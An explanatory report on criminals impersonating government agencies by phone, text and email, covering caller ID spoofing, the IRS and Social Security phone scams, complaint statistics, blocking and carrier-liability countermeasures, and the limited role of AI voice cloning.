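# Protecting trust in official state communications against AI impersonation

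## Why a citizen cannot easily check who is calling

Official contact is any contact a public body makes with citizens. Tax offices, courts, police forces, benefit agencies and ministers contact the public by phone call, text message, email, letter, home visit and broadcast. In an impersonation scam, a criminal pretends to be a public body or one of its officials, usually to get money or personal data. These scams succeeded for years without artificial intelligence, but criminals have more recently added synthetic voices, or machine-generated speech. Some of these are cloned voices, which imitate a particular person.

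The FBI, the federal investigative police of the United States, runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims. *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), a public warning the FBI issued on 17 September, reports nearly 61,000 complaints of these impersonation scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. The criminals mostly phoned, though some used texts and emails. In most cases the caller accused the victim of a crime, or of some connection with one, and threatened arrest or prosecution.

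Governments want people to disbelieve criminals but still trust the tax office, which is difficult because the two can look exactly alike on a phone screen.

Part of the trouble is that identity checks on phone calls work in only one direction. An institution asks a person security questions before discussing anything by phone. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Authenticated Caller ID Transmission*, note that criminals can steal or guess the answers, and that some have made their calls appear to come from a customer's own number and emptied the customer's account. Still, the institution has the expected answers on file and can refuse to continue. A citizen who answers the phone has no such file on the agency, and so has nothing to compare with the name, badge number and case number a caller may give. Criminals exploit this, and the FBI warns that they use the names and credentials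 of real employees.

The one-way check also helps criminals, because people are used to institutions asking them to confirm who they are. A caller who asks for a date of birth or an account number "for verification" therefore sounds routine. Tu and colleagues describe a scam that exploits this habit, in which a recording tells people that their credit card is under suspicion of fraud and that they must verify their personal details to reactivate it.

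### How each channel came to show an unverified sender

Caller ID, the number or name that a phone shows for an incoming call, spread in the 1990s. The caller's phone company, or sometimes the caller's own equipment, writes a number into the message that sets up the call. Exchanges along the route pass the message on, and the recipient's phone company converts the number into a form that the phone can display. Tu and colleagues point out that nobody has to verify that the caller has a right to the number, and that nothing protects it from alteration on the way. Spoofing means making a call, text or email show a number, name or address that belongs to someone else. To spoof a call, someone only has to enter a false number when the call is set up.

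For decades, few people could choose the number that a call displayed. Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014) explain why the old arrangement worked in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*, a document for the body that sets internet standards. A limited number of phone companies trusted each other to pass on accurate numbers, without any cryptographic check, and regulators could identify and punish companies that misbehaved. Internet calling removed these conditions. Firms that are not traditional phone companies, and that may be outside the country whose numbers they show, can now put calls into the network. Tu and colleagues found that by 2016 some internet phone providers were selling customisable caller ID as a feature, together with tools for calling people in bulk.

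Blocking every call whose displayed number differs from the line it came from would stop honest callers too. Peterson and colleagues cite doctors who phone patients from their own mobiles and want the practice's number to appear, and call centres that display the number of the company they are calling for. They also doubt that a ban on spoofing would achieve much, because the people who do it are already committing other crimes. Later reforms have been narrower. Do Not Originate lists let networks block calls that display numbers used only to receive calls. With signed caller ID, the caller's phone company uses a cryptographic signature to vouch for its customer's right to the number.

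Text messages have their own weakness, because a text can show a name in place of a phone number, such as HMRC for the British tax authority, and the sender chooses that name. Organisations send these texts in bulk through commercial gateways. *'HMRC' scam texts blocked after fraud crackdown* (2018), from the British consumer group Which?, put the price at less than a penny a text. Phones group messages by sender name, so a fake "HMRC" text appears in the same thread as the real ones, where the recipient can see that HMRC has texted them before. People are far more likely to fall for a scam in the name of an organisation that has already sent them something genuine, according to *Fighting SMS impersonation scams* (2024), from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications and the Arts.

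A case in the same Australian document involves a bank, but the scam would work the same way with a tax office. A woman called Niamh in the document received a text in her bank's thread about a loan she had never applied for. She rang the number in the text and asked the woman who answered whether this was a scam. The woman offered to prove that she worked for the bank by sending a reference number through the bank's text service. The number arrived in the same thread, in a second spoofed message, and Niamh moved A$300,000 out of her account.

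Email was originally designed without a way for the receiver to verify the sender named in the From line, and engineers have been adding protections ever since. DMARC, for example, lets the owner of a domain tell receiving servers to reject mail that falsely uses it. None of these protections stops a criminal from registering a similar-looking domain and sending authenticated mail from it, which is why the FBI tells people to watch for addresses that end in .com when they should end in .gov.

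Weak email security can also let attackers forge text messages. American phone companies have long run gateways that turn emails into texts. In *Lost in Translation*, Rao, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested the gateways of AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Google Fi. A gateway selects part of the email's header to use as the sender, and the phone's messaging app then interprets the result. By writing the sender's address in a particular way, the researchers got apps to read an email address as a phone number. They could place forged messages in existing threads on both Android phones and iPhones, and could impersonate businesses that the messaging system marks as verified. The attack required only an internet-connected computer, a domain, free software, and the target's phone number and carrier. So even on a current phone, a message's appearance in an existing thread is poor evidence of who sent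 it.

### What a person can judge

Someone who receives an unexpected official contact can judge it by four things: the channel it came through, the voice or wording, the request, and the result of a call-back check. A call-back check means hanging up and contacting the agency through a number or site found independently.

The channel is the phone number, sender name, message thread or address that a citizen sees. Spoofing can fake it without AI, and a synthetic voice does not change what the screen shows.

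AI affects what a citizen can learn from the voice or wording of a message. Spelling mistakes used to give many scam texts away, but the Department of Infrastructure observes that text generators have removed them. The FBI has warned that since April 2025 criminals have sent AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials, often to other officials and their contacts. Voice was never strong evidence of identity. The card scam that Tu and colleagues describe used audio recorded directly from the card issuer, years before voice cloning was cheap. How much a cloned voice adds depends on whom the criminal is imitating. Nobody knows what "Officer Davis of the warrants unit" should sound like, so in that case a machine mainly saves the criminal the cost of a human caller. Listeners do recognise a minister's voice, and may take it as proof. The FBI also reports scammers who use AI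 to appear on video calls as police or government officials, although others use fake uniforms and a mock office.

The request is harder to disguise, because the money or data must eventually reach the criminal. The FBI's rule is that authorities never phone or text to demand payment or ask for sensitive information, and never take prepaid cards, cryptocurrency or cash by courier. The US health department runs a "Never Ever" campaign for older people on the same principle. A request for gift cards is therefore suspicious even if the caller perfectly imitates a judge's voice. The rule works only as long as every agency follows it, and it is less useful against requests that look ordinary, such as a small road toll payable on a website.

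A call-back check is the strongest of the four, provided the person finds the number independently, which Niamh did not do. A spoofed number or cloned voice does not change who answers at the real agency. Criminals therefore try to prevent the check. The FBI describes callers who keep victims on the line throughout the fraud and urge them not to tell family, banks or the police. It warns that others prepare for victims to seek help by posing as staff of its own complaint centre, approaching people who have already lost money, and setting up copies of the centre's website. The check is also harder when the supposed official is abroad. Between January 2025 and July 2026, criminals who posed as foreign police or diplomats accounted for 1,809 complaints, about 3 per cent of the total, but more than $140 million, nearly 9 per cent of the losses.

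### Two ways to be wrong

If a driver receives a fake text about an unpaid toll and pays, that is a false acceptance, which means treating a fake official message as genuine. If the text is genuine and the driver deletes it, that is a false rejection, which means treating a genuine official message as fake, and the driver may be charged a late fee.

Advising people to be more suspicious reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose, for illustration, that ninety of every hundred toll texts are fake. A driver who pays every time accepts ninety fakes, while a driver who deletes everything rejects ten genuine texts. To reduce both errors at once, drivers need better evidence of where a message came from. *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026), published by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, describes an attempt to provide this evidence,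 under which phone companies must label texts from unregistered sender names "Unverified". The regulator's chair explained that such a text may be a scam or may come from a legitimate organisation that has not registered yet. People who delete everything with that label will therefore lose some genuine messages, at least until most honest senders have registered.

Official statistics capture losses to fake tax inspectors, because victims may file a complaint, but they miss people who ignore a real inspector, because hardly anyone reports that. In *Scammers are making the government harder to trust* (Government Executive, 2026), Caroline Melear of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that people are starting to ignore the government itself, including its real notices. That is plausible, but she does not measure it. The nearest figure comes from a survey for the Australian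 government, in which 35 per cent of the businesses that use sender names said that scams had led customers to disengage from them.

### What the complaint figures can and cannot show

For false acceptance the best yearly series is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), under the heading of government impersonation.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,190 | $394.1 million |
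| 2024 | 17,367 | $405.6 million |
| 2025 | 32,424 | $797.9 million |

Complaints rose 87 per cent in 2025, and losses almost doubled after barely changing the year before. The average loss was about $24,600. People over 60 filed just over a quarter of the complaints and bore more than half of the losses. The rise seems to have continued. If the September 2026 warning counts the same category as the annual report, the first seven months of 2026 brought some 28,500 complaints and more than $800 million in losses, as much money as in all of 2025.

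The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, keeps its own count of fraud reports, which shows slower growth. Reports of government imposters rose 40 per cent in 2025, according to an FTC notice published as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), and losses in the agency's figures rose 17 per cent, from $789 million to about $920 million. Both agencies depend on people coming forward, and few do. Melear cites a Gallup survey of victims of all kinds of scam, in which about 13 per cent had told a federal authority and almost two in three did not know where to complain. Either agency's figures could therefore change considerably because people report more or less often, even if the amount of crime stays the same.

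Of the 32,424 complaints in 2025, 260 mentioned AI, with losses of $7.1 million. Both figures are under 1 per cent of their totals. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up*, a news report of 6 April 2026, gave the figure of 260 and also described the surge in impersonation fraud as fuelled by AI voice and messaging tools. The complaint data neither establish nor refute that description, because of how the FBI arrives at the 260.

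The bureau labels a complaint "AI Related" when it mentions artificial intelligence. A victim who never suspected AI will not mention it, so the more convincing the imitation, the less likely it is to be counted. The FBI makes much the same point about investment fraud, where complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million out of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. A victim may also mistake a human caller who reads a script badly for AI. The true number is probably higher than 260, but nobody can say by how much.

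The count is also imprecise because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. If a fake official appears partway through an investment fraud, the complaint may be counted as investment fraud, and a fake toll text may be counted as phishing. The FBI data also can't show a trend in AI mentions. Only the tables for people over 60 place these mentions beside earlier years, and the bureau notes that it did not capture the label in 2023 or 2024. The FTC attributed part of the 2025 increase in its own figures to text messages about overdue tolls, a scam that doesn't require a voice.

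## The IRS phone scam, 2013–2016

From about 2013, call centres in India phoned huge numbers of Americans. The callers claimed to work for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and threatened people with arrest over unpaid taxes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the office that investigates people who pose as the IRS, called it the largest phone impersonation scam in its history.

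Scammers were impersonating the IRS long before 2013. Timothy Camus, the TIGTA official who led the investigation, pursued men posing as IRS agents as a new recruit in 1991, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *How TIGTA stymied an IRS impersonation scam* (2018). Those men worked from boiler rooms, small offices where people phoned strangers all day and pressed them for money. They dialled by hand, paid long-distance rates and left a money trail that investigators could easily follow. The new version started around 2012 with callers who posed as immigration officials and targeted recent immigrants, Camus told reporters in remarks carried by Federal News Network. By 2013 they were posing as tax agents, which let them threaten almost any adult in the country.

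### One victim's money

On 24 November 2014, a woman in Hernando, Mississippi, identified in court papers as Diana D., took a call from someone posing as an IRS agent. The caller said she owed back taxes and that agents were waiting to arrest her unless she paid immediately. Callers in this scam gave a false name, sometimes with a badge number, and some could recite the last four digits of the victim's Social Security number. TIGTA told the Senate Finance Committee (2015) that they often warned that local police would come to the house if the victim hung up. A victim who believed this would think it dangerous to hang up and call the IRS to check.

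Diana withdrew $19,625 in cash and used it to buy 21 MoneyPaks, a type of prepaid card, at a local shop. Anyone who knows the number on a MoneyPak can move its value to another card, so she lost the money when she read the numbers aloud.

*United States of America v. HGLOBAL* (2016), the Justice Department's indictment of 56 people and five groups of call centres, describes what happened next. Accomplices in the United States, known as runners, bought reloadable debit cards and sent the card numbers to India, where staff registered the cards in stolen names. The staff spread Diana's money over 12 cards in the names of seven people. The same day, a runner used one card to buy two money orders at a Walmart in Mesa, Arizona, and others emptied the remaining 11 in Arizona and Maryland.

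Runners usually paid such money orders into American bank accounts, and some of the money went into hawala transfers. Hawala is an informal system in which brokers pay out money on each other's behalf and settle up later, so no money has to cross a border. A broker abroad would take money from a customer who wanted to send dollars to someone in America. The call centre would have a runner pay that person with scam money, and would collect from the broker. The recipients were expecting a transfer and did not know where the money came from, according to the Justice Department's *Dozens of Individuals Indicted in Multimillion-Dollar Indian Call Center Scam*. Investigators who followed the money therefore kept finding people who had committed no crime. They had more success with the conspirators' emails and chats, which contained the victims' card numbers.

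### The call centre as a business

The call centres divided the work. Data brokers bought lists of names, addresses and phone numbers, sometimes with dates of birth and Social Security numbers. Operators kept attendance, obtained phone lines and drew up invoices. Callers worked from scripts, and payment processors moved the money from card to card. The five groups in the indictment, all in Ahmedabad, India, shared scripts and lists and processed payments for one another. One list held the details of 20,000 people, including their ethnicity. Another listed a woman in San Francisco with a tax debt of $50,000, and a month later a caller took $1,588 from her.

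The accomplices in America worked on commission. For February 2014, one manager in Texas reported $308,920 in card transactions and a commission of $38,616, one-eighth of the total.

Callers at a centre near Mumbai introduced themselves as "Christopher" or "Daniel" and asked for between $500 and $60,000, according to the International Business Times UK's *Mumbai police bust major call centre racket*. Most of the staff were in their twenties, and some thought the work was legitimate. Indian police said the operation employed more than 750 people and took in more than $100,000 a day (Fortune, 2016).

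### Internet calling, spoofing and automatic dialling

The Ahmedabad groups avoided long-distance charges by buying Magic Jacks in bulk. These consumer devices make unlimited calls to American numbers over any internet connection. The groups used about 1,500 Magic Jack numbers, some of them to call the card companies rather than victims. They used one number to handle more than 4,000 debit cards in 2013 alone.

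The Journal of Accountancy describes the Magic Jack's choice of numbers as spoofing, but the indictment shows two different practices. In some calls the criminals used numbers they had obtained themselves, including several with Washington's 202 area code, and a victim who rang one back reached the call centre. In others they displayed a number that belonged to the government. A caller who took $1,472 from an Illinois resident in February 2014 appeared to be using 1-800-829-1040, an IRS helpline. Anyone who looked up that number would find it was genuine. TIGTA was telling people who thought they might owe tax to hang up and ring the same number. The advice was sound, but it required people to trust the number when they dialled it, even though they couldn't trust it on an incoming call.

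An auto-dialler calls a list of numbers and either plays a recording or connects whoever answers to a live caller. Staff no longer had to dial by hand, and Camus said that reports "went through the roof" once the criminals adopted it. People still did the persuading, so the criminals still had to pay wages.

### Calls, victims and losses

TIGTA kept running totals from October 2013. The totals in the table come from TIGTA's *J. Russell George Urges Taxpayers to Remain Vigilant Against Scammers* (2016) and *Inspector General Comments on Indictment of Alleged IRS Phone Fraud Scammers* (2016), and from the Journal of Accountancy.

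| Total as of | Reported calls | Victims who paid | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | over 1 million | over 5,500 | about $29 million | about $5,300 |
| October 2016 | over 1.8 million | over 9,600 | over $50 million | about $5,200 |
| 2018 | not given | 12,469 | $61.9 million | about $4,960 |

A few very large losses raise the average. One victim in Hayward, California, bought 276 prepaid cards over 20 days and lost $136,000. The totals in the indictment, more than 15,000 known victims and hundreds of millions of dollars in losses, are so large partly because it also covers scams involving fake immigration officers, loans and grants.

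In the peak week, people reported 45,000 calls, and 350 of those people had paid. That is about one victim for every 129 reported calls, compared with about one in 190 over the three years to October 2016. If the peak week's victims lost the average amount, the scammers took about $1.7 million that week, or some $39 for each reported call.

These ratios almost certainly overstate how often calls succeeded, because most people who hang up on a scammer tell nobody. In a two-and-a-half-month trial with TIGTA and the Department of Homeland Security, Verizon blocked about 2 million calls that falsely showed an IRS number. That is some 185,000 calls a week, four times as many as people reported in the peak week, and it includes only the calls that one company caught. A survey in Colorado found that 63 per cent of residents over 50 had received an IRS scam call. Some victims also stay silent, but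 they have more reason to report a call than people who lost nothing. If one in ten calls led to a report and every victim came forward, one call in 1,300 would have succeeded in the peak week.

J. Russell George, TIGTA's inspector general, said in March 2016 that the criminals had once found a victim every 40 to 50 calls and now needed 300 to 400. His office's totals do not show a lasting change. Between March and October, people reported about another 800,000 calls and 4,100 victims. That is one victim per 195 calls, close to the earlier ratio. The number of known victims was also growing three times as fast as before. Some of them may have been reporting older losses, but the scam was clearly not in decline.

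### Blocking numbers and calling the callers

Verizon could safely block the spoofed calls because, as Camus explained, the IRS never makes outgoing calls from its toll-free line. A Do Not Originate list works on this principle. It blocks no legitimate calls, but it doesn't stop calls from numbers the criminals control.

TIGTA also worked to shut down the scammers' phone numbers, Camus (2017) told a Senate committee in *Stopping Senior Scams*. When more than three people had reported a number, an agent called it to check that a scammer answered, then asked the phone company to shut it down. Companies shut down 1,056 of the 1,120 numbers that TIGTA identified this way. TIGTA also posted scam numbers online so people could look them up.

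Its most unusual measure was to use an auto-dialler against the criminals. The machine called their numbers more than 141,000 times with a recorded order to stop, which also kept their lines busy. Camus later admitted that nobody would ever know how many people the technical measures had protected. The indictment suggests that losing a number disrupted the scammers only briefly. In November 2014 one call-centre operator received an email explaining that a complaint about an IRS scam had interrupted the supply of numbers and asking for two days' patience.

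Other measures tried to stop victims from paying. In April 2015 callers whose number appeared as "U.S. Government" persuaded a woman in Rochester, New Hampshire, to buy about $4,000 in prepaid cards. They then told her to deposit $8,500 in a bank account to cancel a warrant. A bank teller told her it was probably a scam, and she kept the $8,500. MoneyGram put warnings on its kiosks, and the makers of prepaid cards added one to the signature screen. From April 2016 the criminals told victims to buy iTunes gift cards, which soon accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of payments. This looks like displacement, in which criminals blocked from using one channel, agency or method move to another, although Camus does not say why they switched. Apple then paid for audio warnings in shops.

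IRS Commissioner John Koskinen told the public that if they were surprised to hear from the IRS, the contact was not from the IRS. This rule was workable because the agency generally writes to people before phoning them.

### The raids and what followed

On the night of 4 October 2016, after an anonymous tip, some 200 Indian police officers raided call centres in Thane, near Mumbai, and arrested 70 people. Reports of tax scams to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, fell from about 200 a week to 11 in the week after the raids, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Fewer fake IRS agent scam calls following India's raids* (2016).

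The timing suggests that the raids caused the fall in reports, which had already collapsed when American prosecutors unsealed their indictment on 27 October. TIGTA had aimed its blocking and warnings at Americans, but complaints also fell in Canada, where callers posed as the Canadian tax agency. They dropped from 358 to 25 in a week, according to the Better Business Bureau of Mainland BC's *Crackdown in Mumbai has big impact on CRA tax scam*. Warnings also seem an unlikely explanation for a fall in reported calls, since someone who has been warned still gets the call and can still report it.

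TIGTA's victim count fell 93 per cent, from 834 in October to 61 in December. If the calls had nearly stopped on 5 October, the October count should have been low, but it was well above the average of about 560 a month since March. People may have reported earlier payments late, or the remaining callers may have carried on until the indictment. Camus attributed the fall to his agency's investigations and publicity, while George attributed it to publicity and the Indian arrests.

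The raids probably explain most of the sudden drop in calls, though the arrests alone are unlikely to have stopped every centre from calling. Either the Thane centres made nearly all the calls or their competitors stopped for a while out of fear. The American indictment and the Indian raids overlapped, although the Associated Press, in Fortune (2016), described them as separate cases. The indictment also names the alleged mastermind of the Thane centres, whom Indian police arrested in April 2017.

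The calls partly came back. The Senate Special Committee on Aging's fraud hotline received 387 reports of the IRS scam in 2015, 1,680 in 2016, 381 in 2017 and 282 in 2018, according to McKnight's Senior Living. The drop after 2016 returned reports to about their 2015 level, and the IRS scam was still the one that hotline callers reported most. The Better Business Bureau's *Government Impostor Scams* (2020) gives 2,105 reports for 2017 and 2,300 for 2018, or 40 to 45 a week. That rate was about a fifth of the rate before the raids but four times the low point. The total fell to 251 only in 2019, and by then many scammers were posing as the Social Security Administration instead.

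Courts in the United States sentenced 24 of the defendants to terms of up to 20 years in prison. The defendants in India had not been arraigned by 2018, and in 2020 the Better Business Bureau still found prosecutions and extraditions there rare. *Indian Police Allege IRS, FBI, Other Law Enforcement Not Interested* (Erb, 2017) reports that the police commissioner in Thane complained to Forbes India that one FBI agent had visited and nobody had followed up. American prosecutors in Atlanta later charged another ring involving five Indian call centres, which had taken more than $5.5 million from over 2,000 people.

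## The Social Security phone scam, 2018–2021

In the autumn of 2018, as reports of the IRS scam declined, Americans began to receive large numbers of calls about their Social Security numbers, which employers, banks and government agencies use to identify people. The callers claimed to work for the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that issues the numbers and pays retirement and disability benefits. Some said that the person's number had been linked to a crime, often drug trafficking, and threatened arrest unless the person paid. Others offered to increase the person's benefits for a fee.

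Callers asked for payment by gift card and prepaid card, as in the IRS scam, but also asked people to mail parcels of cash. Early in 2021 a caller persuaded a single mother to send $20,000, her life savings, to a pharmacy in Phoenix, Arizona. Investigators contacted the shipping company and intercepted the parcel, according to the *Congressional Status Update* (2021) from the SSA's Office of the Inspector General (SSA OIG), which investigates fraud against the agency and in its name.

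### Counting the complaints

Gail Ennis, the inspector general, gave the early totals to a Senate committee in January 2020. Her testimony, SSA OIG's *That's Not the Government Calling*, puts complaints at about 15,000 in fiscal 2018, the year to 30 September, and at more than 478,000 in fiscal 2019. The total for fiscal 2020 was over 718,000, according to AARP's *Social Security Impostor Complaints Shatter Record in 2020*, from the American organisation for older people. SSA OIG's *Quarterly Scam Update* (2023) gives figures for the same three months of each year:

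| July to September | Complaints | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 161,376 | 53,800 |
| 2020 | 265,169 | 88,400 |
| 2021 | 58,914 | 19,600 |
| 2022 | 15,571 | 5,200 |
| 2023 | 18,178 | 6,100 |

Part of the rise between 2019 and 2020 may come from a change in how people could complain. The office had struggled to answer its fraud hotline, which received ten times its usual volume in 2019. On 16 November 2019 it opened an online form for reporting Social Security scams, which received more than 111,000 complaints in about its first ten weeks. Some of the people who used the form would probably have given up on the hotline.

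The form can't explain the earlier surge, which also appeared in the FTC's separate count. AARP's *Social Security Scams Are Surging* (2019) reports that the FTC had received 76,000 complaints about Social Security scams in a year, 36,000 of them in the latest two months. The form can't explain the fall either, because it was open both at the peak in 2020 and two years later, when complaints were 94 per cent lower.

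The number of people who lost money seems to have fallen by much less than the number of complaints. In fiscal 2020, 1.4 per cent of complaints reported a loss. If that share held in the peak quarter, about 3,700 of the people who complained had paid. In the same quarter of 2023, 1,391 people reported paying. Known victims would then have fallen by roughly 60 per cent, while complaints fell by 93 per cent. This is probably because most complaints at the peak came from people who had received a recorded call and never believed it. Ennis told reporters in 2021 that the criminals were calling in massive numbers without singling out older people, and called it "just a volume business". Stopping mass calls therefore removes many complaints from people who were in little danger.

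### How a Do Not Originate list works

Verizon had been able to block calls that spoofed the IRS helpline's number because the helpline never makes calls. A Do Not Originate list extends this method to any receive-only number that its owner gives to the phone companies. When a call comes in, the phone company checks the caller ID against the list and drops the call before the phone rings if the number matches. The company doesn't need to know who is calling or what they will say.

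SSA OIG began this process with Verizon in 2019. By January 2020, Ennis told the senators, every major American phone company was blocking all calls that displayed a published field office number. The SSA has about 1,600 of these numbers for the offices where people apply for benefits. According to a Social Security Administration (2020) factsheet, the companies were also blocking many calls that spoofed the agency's toll-free lines. Ennis put the number of blocked calls in the millions.

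The block also protected field offices. When criminals spoofed one field office's number, so many people called back that the office's calls rose tenfold, according to Government Executive's *SSA field offices staff slammed with scam complaints*. These people were in effect checking whether the original call was genuine.

Criminals could still display any number that was not on the list and rely on their story to persuade people. Many Social Security scams needed people to call back after hearing a recording, so the criminals had to control working phone numbers. SSA OIG therefore also asked phone companies to suspend the call-back numbers that the public reported.

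Blocking every call that shows a field office's published number also prevents the office's own staff from displaying that number when they phone someone about a claim. They have to show a different number, which the person may not be able to match to the office. The block reduces false acceptance, but it doesn't help people recognise a genuine call.

### Making gateway carriers liable

Most of the callers were abroad, where American regulators could do little to them. But their calls had to enter the American network through a gateway carrier, a US phone company that accepts calls from other countries and passes them on. SSA OIG could penalize these carriers under Section 1140 of the Social Security Act, which prohibits communications that falsely imply they come from the SSA or have its approval. By September 2023 it had penalized 23 gateway carriers.

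Some of the phone companies that carried the calls did little to check their customers, as an investigation in Vermont showed. In October 2020 thousands of people in the state received the same recorded call in the SSA's name. The state's attorney general traced the calls to Strategic IT Partner, a small Florida company that had passed them on from a source in India. The company had customers in India, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, and had taken no meaningful steps to check whether they were legitimate. On a single day it had sent hundreds of thousands of fraudulent calls into the United States. Under a settlement in April 2021, it may not bring in recorded calls from abroad unless it first verifies that they are wholly legitimate.

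The penalties could be modest, and the office settled one for $17,000 in the summer of 2023. But the legal risk may still outweigh what a company earns from cheap foreign traffic, and the office reported that some carriers had stopped accepting foreign calls or had closed. In March 2021 Ennis said that the authorities had shut down five American firms that had carried hundreds of millions of scam calls from overseas, and that one phone company had dropped a group of customers who together sent 27 million calls a day into the country. That figure includes all of those customers' calls, not only Social Security scams, but it shows how much of the traffic could depend on one company's choice of customers.

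### Why the calls fell

The timing suggests that the Do Not Originate list was not the main cause of the decline in complaints. The major phone companies had blocked the field office numbers by January 2020, but complaints peaked between July and September of that year, so the criminals must have been able to continue with other numbers.

The case that printed warnings reduced complaints is also weak. The SSA put a scam alert on the back of its envelopes and had posted about 293 million of them by June 2021 and 885 million by September 2023. Complaints had dropped to about 5,000 a month by the summer of 2022, and they did not fall further over the next year as the mailings continued. A warning doesn't stop scam calls, and it invites people to report them. Warnings could have reduced complaints if people who recognised the scam stopped reporting it, and they may have saved some people from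 paying. The share of complaints that involved a loss rose from about 1 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 1.9 per cent in the first nine months of fiscal 2021, but this is weak evidence of the warnings' effect, because the share also rises when people who lost nothing stop complaining.

Action against carriers fits the dates better. Ennis announced the closures and the loss of the 27 million daily calls in early March 2021, and the Vermont settlement followed in April. The inspector general's office received about 32,000 complaints in June, less than half as many as in March. Complaints kept falling for another year, as one would expect if carriers were leaving the business one after another.

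Other changes may also have contributed to the drop. American phone companies were introducing signed caller ID in 2021, and criminal cases removed some of the people who collected the money, including an Indiana man who had used at least 53 false identity documents to pick up at least 122 parcels of cash. Criminals might also have switched to impersonating other agencies, but the FTC's count of all government impersonation complaints fell after 2021 too, so this can explain only part of the drop. The carriers are the best-supported explanation, although nobody has separated their effect from that of the other changes.

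### What the scam cost the agency

Staff on the SSA's national phone line handled about 854,000 scam-related calls in fiscal 2019, ten times as many as the year before. The agency estimated that these calls and other scam-related work used more than 100 years of staff time and cost $8.4 million. That is nearly half of the $19 million in losses that victims reported to the FTC over an overlapping year. The work took employees away from deciding benefit claims.

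Staff told auditors that people had become more likely to doubt genuine SSA calls and to insist on an interview at an office, which increased the number of visits. An association of SSA managers surveyed 500 of its members and found that some customers believed the agency's own employees were behind the scam calls.

The people investigating the scam met the same disbelief. Ennis told the Senate that some witnesses did not believe her agents were federal agents and refused to speak to them, which made fraud cases harder to pursue. She did not say how many witnesses refused. Their suspicion was reasonable, since criminals were by then emailing fake letters on her office's letterhead. By 2021 they were sending photographs of invented identity badges and using the names of real officials.

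The office has since told the public that federal officers never text or email photographs of their credentials, which rules out one way for an agent to prove who they are (SSA OIG's *Quarterly Scam Update*, 2025, covering January to March). In its *Quarterly Scam Update* (2026) for April to June, it advises people to "ignore unexpected outreach claiming to be from SSA or SSA OIG" and to verify independently through published contact details. Someone who ignores the outreach without checking it will also ignore a real investigator.

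### An experiment with a fictitious agency

Complaints can't show how many people cooperate with a fake official, because people who never notice the fraud don't report it. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, measured this by staging a mock scam. Posing as an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force", they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area who belonged to a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was almost 86.

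Between October and December 2021 the researchers sent each person two letters and tried to phone them twice. They also emailed the 223 people who had given an email address. All the messages described suspicious activity on a file connected with the person's benefits from Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and asked them to confirm whether the activity was legitimate. The letters and emails gave a toll-free number and a website. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers did not ask for specific consent beforehand.

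The analysis used only the phone conversations, because many participants had no valid email address on file. The researchers sorted people into three groups:

| Group | What the person did | People | Financial literacy, % correct | Scam awareness (higher = less aware) | With dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement | Neither answered nor called in | 441 (68.5%) | 74.7 | 2.17 | 14.3% |
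| Engagement | Spoke to the agent but expressed doubt and gave nothing away | 97 (15.1%) | 80.0 | 2.25 | 4.1% |
| Conversion | Spoke without doubt, or gave or confirmed personal information | 106 (16.4%) | 72.8 | 2.55 | 14.2% |

The 16.4 per cent understates how well the approach worked on the people it reached. Only 203 participants spoke to an agent, and just over half of them were in the conversion group. About 12 per cent of all participants shared personal information, and nearly 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Of the 17 who rang the number in the letter or email, 12 converted, a higher rate than among those who answered a call, though with so few people the difference could be chance. These 17 made the same mistake Niamh made with her bank, which was to ring back on a number that the supposed agency had supplied.

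Low scam awareness was the most consistent predictor of conversion, and it still predicted conversion when the researchers left out the 82 people with dementia. The sceptical group scored highest on financial literacy and cognition, but those differences were not statistically significant without the people with dementia. Age, sex, education, income, loneliness and general trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The awareness result gives some support to public warnings, but the study did not test whether raising awareness changes behaviour. People who know more about scams may be more cautious for other reasons, and the experiment took place after the SSA had posted hundreds of millions of warning envelopes.

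Yu and colleagues think real scams would succeed more often than theirs, since their agent applied no pressure and the agency did not exist. Their participants were also mostly white and well educated, so the figures may not hold for older people in general. Another reason for caution is that the conversion group included people who only told the caller they had not changed their account, which is a smaller step than mailing $20,000 in cash.

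The experiment also can't measure false rejection, because it included no similar call from a genuine agency. The 97 sceptics might have rejected one as well. The 441 people who never spoke to an agent had not necessarily spotted a fake. They may have been out, or may never answer unknown numbers, and would then have missed a real call from the SSA too.

A study of people in their eighties does not show that age makes people vulnerable. In fiscal 2019, 81 of every 100,000 Americans in their twenties reported losing money to a government impersonator, about twice the rate among people aged 80 or over. The median loss was $3,000 for the older victims and $1,000 for those in their twenties.

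### Social Security scams in 2025 and 2026

Complaints to the inspector general roughly doubled during 2025, to nearly 10,000 a month, according to FEDweek's *Social Security Scams Thriving but Below Record Highs, IG Says*. They then seem to have eased. SSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 33,180 complaints in the six months to March 2026, or about 5,500 a month. That is close to the 2022 level and one-sixteenth of the peak.

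The number of people who reported having paid rose, however. It was 513 in April to June 2025, according to SSA OIG's *Quarterly Scam Update* (2025), and 836 in the same months of 2026. Some of that increase may come from another change to the reporting form, which the office expanded in the summer of 2025.

Criminals still impersonate the SSA more than any other federal agency. The Social Security Administration's *Slam the Scam Day* (2026) reports that the FTC received more than 330,000 complaints about impersonation of all government agencies in 2025, a rise of 25 per cent. In May, however, the FTC (2026) reported a 40 per cent rise. The SSA published its figure in February, so complaints that the FTC added in between may explain the difference.

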